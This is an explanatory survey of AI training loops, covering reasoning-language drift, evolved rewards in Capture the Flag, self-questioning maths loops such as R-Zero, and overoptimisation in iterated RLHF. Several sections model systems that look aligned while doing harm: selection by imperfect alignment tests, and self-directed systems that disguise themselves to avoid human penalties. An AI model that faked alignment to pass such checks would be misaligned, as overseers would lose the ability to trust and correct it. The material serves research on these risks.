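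Training can have a similar effect on a single model's reasoning. Developers often reward a model only for its final answer, so the text it writes before that answer is free to change, like the English between the two translators. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) compared this kind of training with imitation of written solutions, using three small models and school mathematics problems. To measure readability, they showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the answer it was leading to.

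| Readability after answer-only reward, relative to imitation | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers are three small instruction-tuned models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Readers are other runs of the same model and method | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Negative numbers mean that answer-only reward made the reasoning harder to follow. The second row is in effect a cross-play test. Llama runs that began from the same model and trained on the same problems drifted in different directions, so they had trouble following one another. Qwen's reasoning stayed readable, probably because it could already solve most of the problems before training and had little to learn. The readers were small models, so these figures only indirectly measure what a person would understand.

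Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that becomes certain of the right answer counts as drifting without limit, even if its reasoning is perfectly clear. The proof therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce performance. The practical evidence is more worrying. They cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. DeepSeek-R1's developers also found that rewarding consistent use of one language made the reasoning easier to read but the answers somewhat worse.

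## Population-based training: rewards that are inherited and selected

In the loops described so far, the designers wrote the reward formula and training did not change it, although new opponents or partners could change which behaviour got the most reward. Population-based training can change the formula itself. It replaces weak models with altered copies of strong ones, unlike a league, where exploiters never replace a main agent. If the program also copies and alters the reward formula, the training signal evolves over the generations.

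### Train, compare, copy, perturb

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, designed the method to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training update. Each member of the population has its own network parameters θ and hyperparameters h, and repeats four steps:

1. Train: update θ many times, using the settings h.
2. Compare: measure performance and set it against the rest of the population.
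3. Copy: if performance is too low, replace both θ and h with those of a better member.
4. Perturb: change the copied h at random, then go back to training.

In one version, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%, then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2.

A copy therefore inherits its parent's training settings and, unlike offspring in biological evolution, everything its parent has learned. In tests on three-dimensional navigation games, copying both the parameters and the settings helped more than copying either alone.

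The measure used for comparison can also differ from the objective used for training. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two numbers, θ₀ and θ₁, and the goal of maximising

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

Two models start at (0.9, 0.9), and neither can train on Q directly. One can only shrink θ₀ and the other can only shrink θ₁, so on its own each gets stuck at Q = 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. When the weaker model copies the better one every four steps and slightly changes its direction of training, they reach the maximum of 1.2, because selection on Q combines their two incomplete training objectives.

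Selection can also favor models that exploit flaws in the measure used. For image generators, the researchers selected models on one version of a quality score and reported another, because selecting on the reported score might have overfitted the models to it. The method is greedy because it copies whichever models are currently ahead. Populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable results.

### Capture the Flag

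In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let the reward evolve as well. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map varied from game to game, and the agents saw only the pixels on their own screens.

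The stated objective was to win, but an agent took 4,500 actions in a game and received its team's result only at the end. Training also discounted rewards by 1% for each action of delay. At 15 actions per second, a reward one minute away counted for about a ten-thousandth of an immediate one, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing.

The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, being tagged, or the opponents capturing a flag. Each agent had a table w that assigned a reward or penalty to each event. If ρₜ is the event at step t, γ = 0.99 is the discount and φ stands for the hyperparameters, the two objectives are

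J_inner(π | w) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ]

J_outer(w, φ) = E[ P(the agent's team wins) ]

Both objectives are averages over maps, teammates and opponents. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise the inner objective while the reward table stays fixed. Population-based training adjusts the table and the hyperparameters to maximise the outer objective, so each table is scored by how often the agents trained on it win.

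The program periodically compared two of the 30 agents in the population, using Elo ratings from training games to estimate how often a team of the first would beat a team of the second. If the estimate was below 70%, the losing agent copied the other's network, reward table and hyperparameters. Taken literally, this rule applies even to closely matched pairs, so a small lead was enough for an agent's reward table to be copied. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and no further change was allowed for 1,000 games.

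The designers decided which events were good and which were bad, and only the starting sizes of the rewards were random, between 0.1 and 10. Later changes were always by 20%, so no reward or penalty could change sign. For example, the penalty for an opponent's capture could shrink but never become a reward.

### What the evolved rewards added

After about 450,000 games, the agents were considerably stronger than strong human players. Agents trained by self-play on hand-set rewards, the points that Quake III awards, levelled off below the human level. Those agents also lacked a population and a network that worked on two timescales, so this gap does not isolate the effect of the reward. In a side test that comes closer to isolating it, the researchers had pairs of trained agents collect flags with no opponents present, a task they had not trained on.

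| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake III points | 9 |
| Population, Quake III points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, two-timescale network | 37 |

Only the reward differs between the second and third rows. The test measures navigation and teamwork, however, and winning also requires dealing with opponents.

Jaderberg and colleagues show that the weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. Agents also defended their base more often towards the end. The Quake III points include no penalty for an opponent capturing the flag, so the hand-set reward left out something that matters for winning.

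This looks like sharpening of the training signal, in the sense used earlier, because the signal changed in a direction that produced more wins. But some of the changes may not have helped. An agent that wins because of its network passes on its whole reward table, including entries that made no difference.

Two professional games testers then played as a team against a fixed pair of agents to look for weaknesses. After twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of games on random maps and drew 6.3%. On a single fixed map that the agents had never trained on, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated to avoid them. The outer objective rewarded winning on varied maps against other members of the population, none of which could study an opponent in this way.

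### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already given a general account of such rewards. They separate fitness, which scores an agent's whole life, from reward, which drives its learning. For a given agent and a given range of environments, the optimal reward is

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns with reward r, and F is the fitness function. Nothing in this definition requires r* to resemble F.

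In their experiment, a simulated animal lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step when it is not hungry. Drinking does not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst even though thirst was not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst. But if the penalty was too large, avoiding thirst became so rewarding that the animals ate less.

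The penalty helps because the animal has limited time to learn. With unlimited time, it could in principle work out from hunger alone that it needs to drink. The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner and its surroundings as well as on the goal. If the animal could eat while thirsty, the same reward would still send it to the water, and it would eat less because of the trips.

### When the outer selection stops or changes

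The Capture the Flag agents would face a similar problem if selection for winning stopped. Their networks would keep learning to maximise the internal reward, but nothing would remove a reward table that no longer led to wins. If the program kept copying and perturbing tables at random, the reward weights would drift randomly.

The Quake III points could reward an agent for repeatedly losing and recovering its own flag. An agent earns 2 points for tagging an opponent who carries the flag and 1 for returning it, and loses none when an opponent takes it. Picking up and capturing the other team's flag earns 7 in total. An agent that could let its flag go and win it back three times in the time one capture takes would earn 9 points instead of 7, without scoring. Selection for winning would tend to eliminate point values that encouraged this. Jaderberg and colleagues selected for winning throughout,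 so their results don't show how quickly such behaviour would spread without that selection.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a change in what selection rewards. Copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce. If training rewards only the task, the most successful lineage always chooses the task. It then dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct.

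They also study an agent that chooses each action roughly in proportion to how often that action has been rewarded. In an invented example, the agent has been rewarded 90 times for good conduct and 10 times for the task, so it picks the task 10% of the time. Twenty rounds of task-only training raise this to 25%, and 80 rounds raise it to 50%. With twice as much early experience, reaching either level would take twice as many rounds. Good conduct therefore declines gradually, and violations become more common well before the agent's most frequent choice changes. An agent that forgets old experience is easier to retrain.

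These results depend on all copies sharing rewards and on those that make the wrong choice leaving no offspring. Brennan and colleagues found similar effects of memory in small neural networks, but they do not claim that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models.

### Selection by an imperfect test

In Capture the Flag, the outer selection measured the stated objective directly, because the game's rules decide who wins. No such rule exists for whether a model is good for people. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models selected by an imperfect test. Each model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has one number for how well it scores on an alignment test and another for how much good or harm it does. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it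 scores well but does harm, whether or not there is any intent to deceive.

The share of beliefs that are deceptive depends mainly on the correlation between the two numbers. With no correlation, the share was a quarter before selection and about 35% after. With perfect correlation, it was zero.

Another set of simulations drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, 32% of the final population's beliefs were counted as deceptive. This comparison exaggerates the growth because the final figure includes every belief that scores well and does harm, including some from the neutral cluster.

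Mutation, which swaps in new beliefs at random, gave selection more to work with. Under strong selection it raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value did not improve. Eicher then tried several remedies:

- Improving the evaluator over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores.
- Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered true value.
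- Combining both with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant loss in test scores.

These results all depend on the assumption that doing harm affects reproduction only through the test. A better evaluator helps almost by construction, because the simulation represents it as a closer correlation between score and value. The model also treats beliefs as independent of one another. It shows how a flawed test can spread harmful traits, but its percentages are not estimates for real systems.

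### Farms with written constitutions

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses OpenAI's language model gpt-6-luna to make the decisions in a simulated economy. Each of 100 farms grows either barley or hops, and has to trade for the other to make beer. Each farm follows a written constitution, which its trading partners can read. The farm decides how much of its beer to give to humans and invests the rest in expansion. In every round 40 farms die, and each survivor's chance of replacing them with new farms depends on how much it invested. A new farm inherits its parent's constitution.

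The constitutions also change. In each round, each farm has a 25% chance of having the model rewrite one of its principles from scratch, based on recent results. All farms then revise their constitutions to add what they have learned. Chassang ran the economy ten times for each of four starting constitutions, with 100 rounds per run. All four called for farms to return at least half of their beer to humans, although the last allowed 30% when a partner had no commitment to share.

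| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share only | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic: relax these rules when sharing is low | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

In the first three groups, the share had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. Sharing declined in the pragmatic group too, but stayed higher throughout. Refusing to trade also has a downside. The third group gave humans a larger share than the second but barely more beer, because a quarter of its trades failed.

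Selection can act quickly here. A farm that keeps all its beer invests twice as much as one that gives away half. While such farms are rare and others still trade with them, they win new farms at twice the average rate, so their numbers grow by a factor of 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 per round. At that rate, one such farm would become about ten in seven rounds.

Rewriting may matter as much as selection. If each of the ten principles a constitution can hold is equally likely to be rewritten, a given principle has a 2.5% chance of disappearing in each round. It would then survive 100 rounds in only about 8% of lineages, even if selfish farms had no advantage. The comparison between constitutions doesn't separate the effects of rewriting and selection. Chassang chose the high rates of death and rewriting to speed up the simulation, so its timescale means little for real systems.

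A simpler mathematical version explains why refusing to trade delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Suppose farms that share half their beer trade only with each other. A few selfish newcomers find almost nobody to trade with and die out. But if chance and rewriting push selfish farms above a third of the population, they grow faster than the sharing farms, because they have enough partners and invest everything. Chassang proves that with rare but continuing mutations, a large population spends almost all its time in the selfish state. The pragmatic strategy does better because it stops both sharing and excluding others when it is in the minority, so it doesn't lose ground.

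These results rest on two strong assumptions: that sharing with humans brings a farm nothing in return, and that partners can see each other's real constitutions. If a farm could show a false constitution, refusing to trade with selfish partners would protect much less.

### After human control ends

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask what would happen if humans first enforced alignment and later lost control over which systems multiply. In their model, an aligned system spends a fraction c of its resources on serving humans, while a self-directed one spends all of its resources on copying itself.

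While humans are in control, they can penalise systems they judge to be self-directed, but a harsher penalty isn't always better. In one example, an aligned system loses 10% of its copies because of its alignment, the judges are wrong 10% of the time, and a self-directed system can give up 15% of its copies to look aligned and avoid all penalties. With a penalty of 30%, aligned systems keep 87% of their copies and disguised systems keep 85%. With a penalty of 90%, mistaken punishments leave aligned systems with only 82%, so the disguised systems do better. This result depends on the disguise working perfectly for a fixed loss of copies. It also depends on judges sometimes punishing aligned systems by mistake, and without those mistakes a harsher penalty would never favour disguised systems.

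Once control ends, the penalties disappear but the cost of alignment remains. Suppose that humans help aligned and self-directed systems equally, and that failures affecting all copies at once are rare. If alignment costs 5% of copies per cycle of training and deployment, and there are 50 cycles in a human generation, then the number of fully aligned systems relative to fully self-directed ones falls by a factor of

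0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

The decay also depends on the starting mix. If 99% of systems were aligned when control ended, about 88% would still be aligned after one human generation and 37% after two. The decay requires both a supply of less aligned variants and a competitive disadvantage for aligned systems, so it would not happen if there were no self-directed systems at the start and none ever arose.

It also needs humans to stop treating the two kinds of system differently. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours full alignment if (2s − 1)B ≥ c, where s is the chance that humans judge a system correctly, B is the reward for systems judged aligned, and c is the growth lost to alignment, with B and c both measured as fractions of normal growth. If humans are right 75% of the time and alignment reduces growth by 5%, a reward of 10% is enough. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection, although in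 practice developers choose which AI systems to build on.

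## Language models that set their own training problems

In Capture the Flag, the game supplied the problems and its rules determined the winner. A language model learning mathematics needs someone to write questions and work out the answers, which is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore built loops in which models write their own questions and, in some cases, their own answers. Test scores usually rise at first, but in the best-studied loop they then fell, and after ten rounds the model was worse at mathematics than before the loop began.

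### The questioner and the solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same language model. One is the questioner, which writes mathematics problems, and the other is the solver, which answers them. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver stays frozen while the questioner trains. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the questioner's reward depends on how many of the ten answers match the most common one.
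2. The questioner then stays frozen and writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each of these ten times too, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A filter keeps only the questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. The new solver then goes back to step 1.

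If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the questioner's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetition. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn nothing. The reason for aiming at one half is that the training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If all the answers earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare. The variance of the solver's reward, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.09 when p is 90%.

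The repetition penalty groups questions with similar wording and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 100, each of 20 near-identical questions would lose 0.2.

None of these steps uses the correct answer, because p measures agreement. In an invented example, the right answer to a question is 15, but the solver answers 12 half the time, 15 four times in ten, and something else otherwise. The questioner earns the full reward, the question passes the filter, and the solver then trains to answer 12. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *AERO* that majority voting can trap a model in a loop that confirms its own mistakes. Each solver also writes the labels for the next one, so the training signal can drift.

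### Answers from a program interpreter

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by taking the answers from Python. One model plays both roles. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program. If the program works, its output is the correct answer. The model then practises predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or reconstructing the program from examples.

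The reward for writing a task is zero if the solver always or never gets it right. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the solver's average success rate, so a task solved once in eight attempts gets 0.875 and one solved half the time gets 0.5. An interpreter checks the answers, so even a rare success is a correct solution. The same formula would be risky in R-Zero, where widely scattered answers often mean that a question is ambiguous or its label is wrong.

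Practising on these programs raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. But correct labels don't guarantee the best score. In Huang and colleagues' tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, Absolute Zero scored 46.4 in mathematics and R-Zero scored 49.1, perhaps because R-Zero practises mathematics directly. Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, which the Python interpreter couldn't penalise because it checks only the answers.

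### A target that moves

Even when every label is correct, the questioner can lag behind the solver. Fan and colleagues prove that this lag can send the questioner in the wrong direction. In their simplified model, the solver has an ability φ and each question has a difficulty τ on the same scale. The solver succeeds with probability

σ(φ − τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ − φ))

The questioner does best when this is 50%, which happens when τ equals φ.

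If the solver's ability is 0 and the questions' difficulty is 0.3, the solver succeeds 43% of the time. Lowering the difficulty to 0.2 raises the R-Zero reward from 0.85 to 0.90.

If the solver's ability then rises to 0.5, it succeeds on 55% of the old questions and 57% of the easier ones. Making the questions easier now lowers the reward from 0.90 to 0.85.

According to the theorem, this reversal happens whenever the questions cluster at a difficulty between the solver's old and new abilities. In that case, any small enough update that raises the questioner's current reward lowers its reward in the next round. In the example, the reversal occurs at difficulties between 0 and 0.5. Questions with a difficulty of 0.8 are too hard for both the old and new solver, so making them easier raises the questioner's reward in both rounds.

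When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, the difficulty of the questions rose and fell. The fourth questioner's questions were easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again. This looks like the cycling in naive self-play, although here a good update becomes outdated because the solver learns.

The theorem covers only one update, though. In the next round, the questioner trains against the new solver and can correct itself. The theorem therefore explains unsteady difficulty and wasted training better than a lasting fall in the solver's scores.

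*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a moving target need not cause a collapse. Its method kept a reward that peaks when half the answers agree, but changed how the loop discourages repetition. The questions became steadily harder over five rounds, and the first solver's accuracy on them fell from 55% to 41%. Each questioner also stayed close to its target, with the solver it trained against answering between 47% and 51% of its questions correctly. The solver's test scores rose throughout.

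### Ten rounds of R-Zero

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, and the starting score comes from the *R-Zero* project page. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge which pseudo-labels were correct.

| Round | Mathematics score | Correct pseudo-labels |
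|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the next two added only about one point. In Li, He and colleagues' run, the score had fallen to 42.9 by round five, about where it started. Larger models kept their gains longer. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, while an 8-billion-parameter model was past its peak after five rounds but still about four points above its starting score.

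Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, continued the loop for ten rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model again peaked in round three, at 49.1, but by round ten it had fallen to 34.6, below the 46.2 they measured before training.

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, also checked 200 questions from each round. A question counted as invalid if, for example, it left out a necessary condition or contradicted itself. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that passed the filter, only 27.6% were valid.

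These figures imply that a valid question was about 0.6 times as likely to pass the filter as an invalid one. This is probably because the solver gives scattered answers to questions with no definite answer, which makes them look moderately difficult. The filter also discards many valid questions for being too easy. It was still useful early on, when most questions were valid. Removing it lowered Huang and colleagues' best mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4.

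The questions also became repetitive in ways that the penalty missed. In round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of sampled training questions. The penalty grouped questions by wording, which split the largest type into 22 groups, so each question lost much less reward than it should have. Li, He and colleagues used another model to check for new questions that repeated old ones, and found that the repeated share rose from 71% to 84% over five rounds, even as the repetition penalty fell.

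*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that R-Zero's questions also grew much longer. A measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered, mostly because longer questions contain more distinct pairs. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length rather than to deeper reasoning.

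The formula rewarded disagreement among the solver's answers, whatever the cause, and had no term for length or invalid questions. That flaw was there from the start, but the solver's training signal drifted because a growing share of the labels were wrong or belonged to questions with no right answer.

### Harder questions or worse labels

The loop is meant to produce harder questions, but the quality of its labels also declined. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues tested fixed solvers on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct.

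| Questions from | Round 1 solver's accuracy | Round 3 solver's accuracy | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59% | 61% | 79% |
| Round 2 | 53% | 53.5% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 47% | 50.5% | 63% |

The first solver did not change between tests, so its falling accuracy must come from the questions. Some were probably harder, but invalid questions also lower measured accuracy, because GPT-4o's answer to a question with no right answer is arbitrary. Both audits found a steep decline in label accuracy, though the level also depends on the judge and the sample. Gemini put the third round at 49% instead of 63%.

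The two causes are also linked, because the solver's majority vote is less reliable on harder questions. Li, Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to separating them. They had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a training set of 1,273, changing their difficulty as little as possible. Training on the repaired set gave a final mathematics score of 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the original.

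The model scored 46.2 beforehand, so invalid questions removed nearly all the benefit of training. Ten rounds of R-Zero, by contrast, lowered the score well below its starting point. Either the damage from invalid questions builds up over the rounds or something else adds to it.

One possible explanation is that valid questions had wrong labels. By round ten, 49% of R-Zero's questions were valid, a partial recovery from round five. But the majority answer, used as the label, was correct for only 2% of those valid questions, counting missing answers as wrong. The solver still scored 34.6 on the benchmarks, so probably either the questions had become far too hard for it or it often failed to give a usable answer.

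Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the collapse. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in round one, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in round three, when 49% were. They suspect the main cause is a loss of variety from training only on the model's own output, which also happens in repeated distillation. The comparison shows that the decline doesn't start at the same label accuracy in every model. But wrong labels may harm small models more, so it is weak evidence that labels matter less than variety.

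When Huang and colleagues used one model both to set and to solve problems, the labels were less accurate than with separate models. The share of correct labels fell from 63% in round one to 33% in round three, while with separate models it fell from 71% to 49%. The shared model's score peaked after the first round. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but there a wrong answer cannot become a label just because the model is confident in it.

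### Human examples, documents and a fixed scale

Yu and colleagues stabilised the loop with a small amount of outside data. Their system, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers gathered from the web. The questioner receives up to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both the examples and the generated questions, but only those of medium difficulty. Question length and variety stayed steady throughout training.

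Fan and colleagues removed the moving target in their system, DARC. The questioner receives a document and a target success rate τ of 80%, 50% or 20%. A frozen solver then measures the actual success rate D, and the reward is

1 − |D − τ|

or −1 if the question isn't based on the document. Because this solver never changes, a question that is the right difficulty in one update is still the right difficulty in the next. Once the questioner has finished training, the main solver works through its questions from easy to hard.

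The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3. SPICE, another questioner–solver loop, takes its questions and answers from documents. General-Reasoner was trained on all of WebInstruct.

| System | Outside data | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
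| SPICE, as rerun by Fan and colleagues | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| R-Few | 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| DARC | Documents | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| General-Reasoner | All of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few's results suggest that a few thousand examples can provide much of the benefit of a far larger set, at least for the larger model. The examples both guide the questioner and give the solver some reliable answers, and the comparison with R-Zero doesn't show which use matters more.

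DARC's documents improved the labels only slightly. Fan and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter model's answers with and without the document, on questions where the two differed. The answer with the document won 50.9% of the time overall, and 39.2% when the document was longer than about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). Replacing the document-based labels with ordinary majority votes reduced the 13.6-point gain in average mathematics score by 1.7 points. Training only on easy questions reduced it by 1.4 points.

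The fixed scale produced questions that were useful to models other than the one that wrote them. Questions from the 4-billion-parameter questioner raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 63.3 to 70.9, almost as much as questions from its own questioner. But DARC trains the questioner once and then the solver once, with no later generations in which the questions could deteriorate. Its success therefore doesn't show that a fixed scale would keep a repeated loop stable.

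### Checking the questions and the votes

Li, He and colleagues kept the repeated loop but gave the questioner a memory of earlier rounds. For each question, another model writes a short program that solves it, and the questioner loses reward if the program is too similar to those for earlier questions. Two word problems about different objects therefore count as repeats if the same calculation solves both. About 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose in every round and reached 52.6 in round five. Without the memory, the best score was 49.6.

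Gao and colleagues tried to make the labels more reliable without outside help. Their method takes the solver's two most common answers to a problem and has the model solve it again twice, each time assuming that a different one of those answers is wrong. The method accepts a label only if both new attempts agree. Gao and colleagues report average gains of 4.6% and 5.1% for the two sizes of Qwen3. But the same model makes both attempts, so the same misconception can affect both. If one of the original answers was right, the model also has to return to it in the attempt that assumes it is wrong.

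They also address the lag between questioner and solver by using the current round's data to train the model's question-writing and the previous round's data to train its answering.

Li, Huang and colleagues built R-Quest to tackle invalid questions directly. Before the loop begins, they use examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol to train the solver to reject flawed questions. During the loop, the solver judges each new question several times. If it rejects the question more than half the time, the questioner receives a negative reward of ½ − u, where u is the share of rejections.

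A question that passes this check earns the usual reward for uncertainty only if it is new. A frozen copy of the original model compares it with eight others from the same batch, and a single match cancels the reward. If 10% of the batch is the same type of problem, the question passes about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). At 30%, it passes about 6% of the time. Using sixteen comparisons made the questions more varied but lowered the solver's score, possibly because it also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

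With both checks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored above R-Zero's best result in every round and reached 51.9 in round ten. At least 94% of its questions were valid from round four on. When the researchers removed the validity check, the score collapsed in later rounds. Without the novelty check, it declined only mildly and stayed above its starting point. This suggests that invalid questions do more lasting damage than repeated ones, and that five rounds may be too few to show whether R-Diverse's memory is enough on its own.

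R-Quest's judge of validity changes along with the solver, so it could drift as well. But its accuracy on a fixed set of test questions, averaged over valid and invalid questions, rose from 65% to 73%. The solver scored lower with a frozen judge, as one might expect from *J-Zero*. The original labelled examples made up 10% of the solver's training data in every round, which probably helped keep the judge from drifting. These labels came from a stronger model, so R-Quest depends on outside judgement even though it doesn't call that model again during the loop. GPT-5.6-Sol also graded the final questions, so another judge might find fewer of them valid, though this problem doesn't affect the benchmark scores.

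### More rounds or more data

Even when every label is correct, repeated rounds of training may help only because they produce more training data. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) tested this with programs in Lua, a small programming language. Qwen3-4B wrote programs and predicted what they would print, and the interpreter supplied the true output. Programs whose output the model mispredicted at least once in four attempts joined a training pool, which grew from 300 to 900 and then 2,100 programs over three rounds. Each round trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, so earlier rounds affected later models only through the programs they added.

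On a new exam of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose from 8.3% before training to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% after the first, second and third rounds. The result did not meet Schröder's preregistered criteria because the first round added almost nothing, but the gains in the second and third rounds were clear. The same loop produced no gain on software repository tasks or with a 27-billion-parameter model.

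Schröder then had the original model write all the programs and trained it once on 2,100 that were difficult for it, after which it scored 14.6%. A single round with the same amount of data therefore achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. The remaining difference of 2.1 points was too uncertain to show that better models had written better problems.

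## Learned judges and preferences that run in circles

An interpreter can check what a program prints, but it can't check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks like this, developers usually train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y), and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

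P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. Training fits the scores to a set of human comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, or policy, to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a KL penalty. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. As the policy's answers move away from that data, it can find ones that score well but people dislike. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on this problem, known as overoptimisation. They found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger reward model. If the reward model never changes, the policy is exploiting a flaw in a fixed objective,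 rather than following one that drifts.

### New comparisons in every round

A common remedy is to collect new comparisons, train a new reward model on them, train the policy again and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this loop. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one, standing in for human labellers. This model's score, called the gold score, was also the measure of progress. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the comparisons had 70 million.

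After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores had narrowed. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

The best reward models were trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size, worked less well. At this size, averaging the reward models from different rounds did not match training on all the comparisons, though combining reward models worked much better when they had 160 million parameters.

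Restarting the policy from the base model in every round was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made its answers less varied, which left it less to learn from. Its KL penalty also measured distance from the latest starting point, which moved with the policy each round. Restarting discards the policy's bad behaviour, while the pooled comparisons preserve what the reward model has learned about it. But each policy also loses whatever good behaviour its predecessor had learned.

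This is evidence against the view that objectives must drift when models produce their own training data. The policy wrote the answers, but a judge it could not change labelled the newest ones in each round, including any that exploited the last reward model. However, the study can't detect errors in the gold judge, and human labellers may be less consistent than a fixed model.

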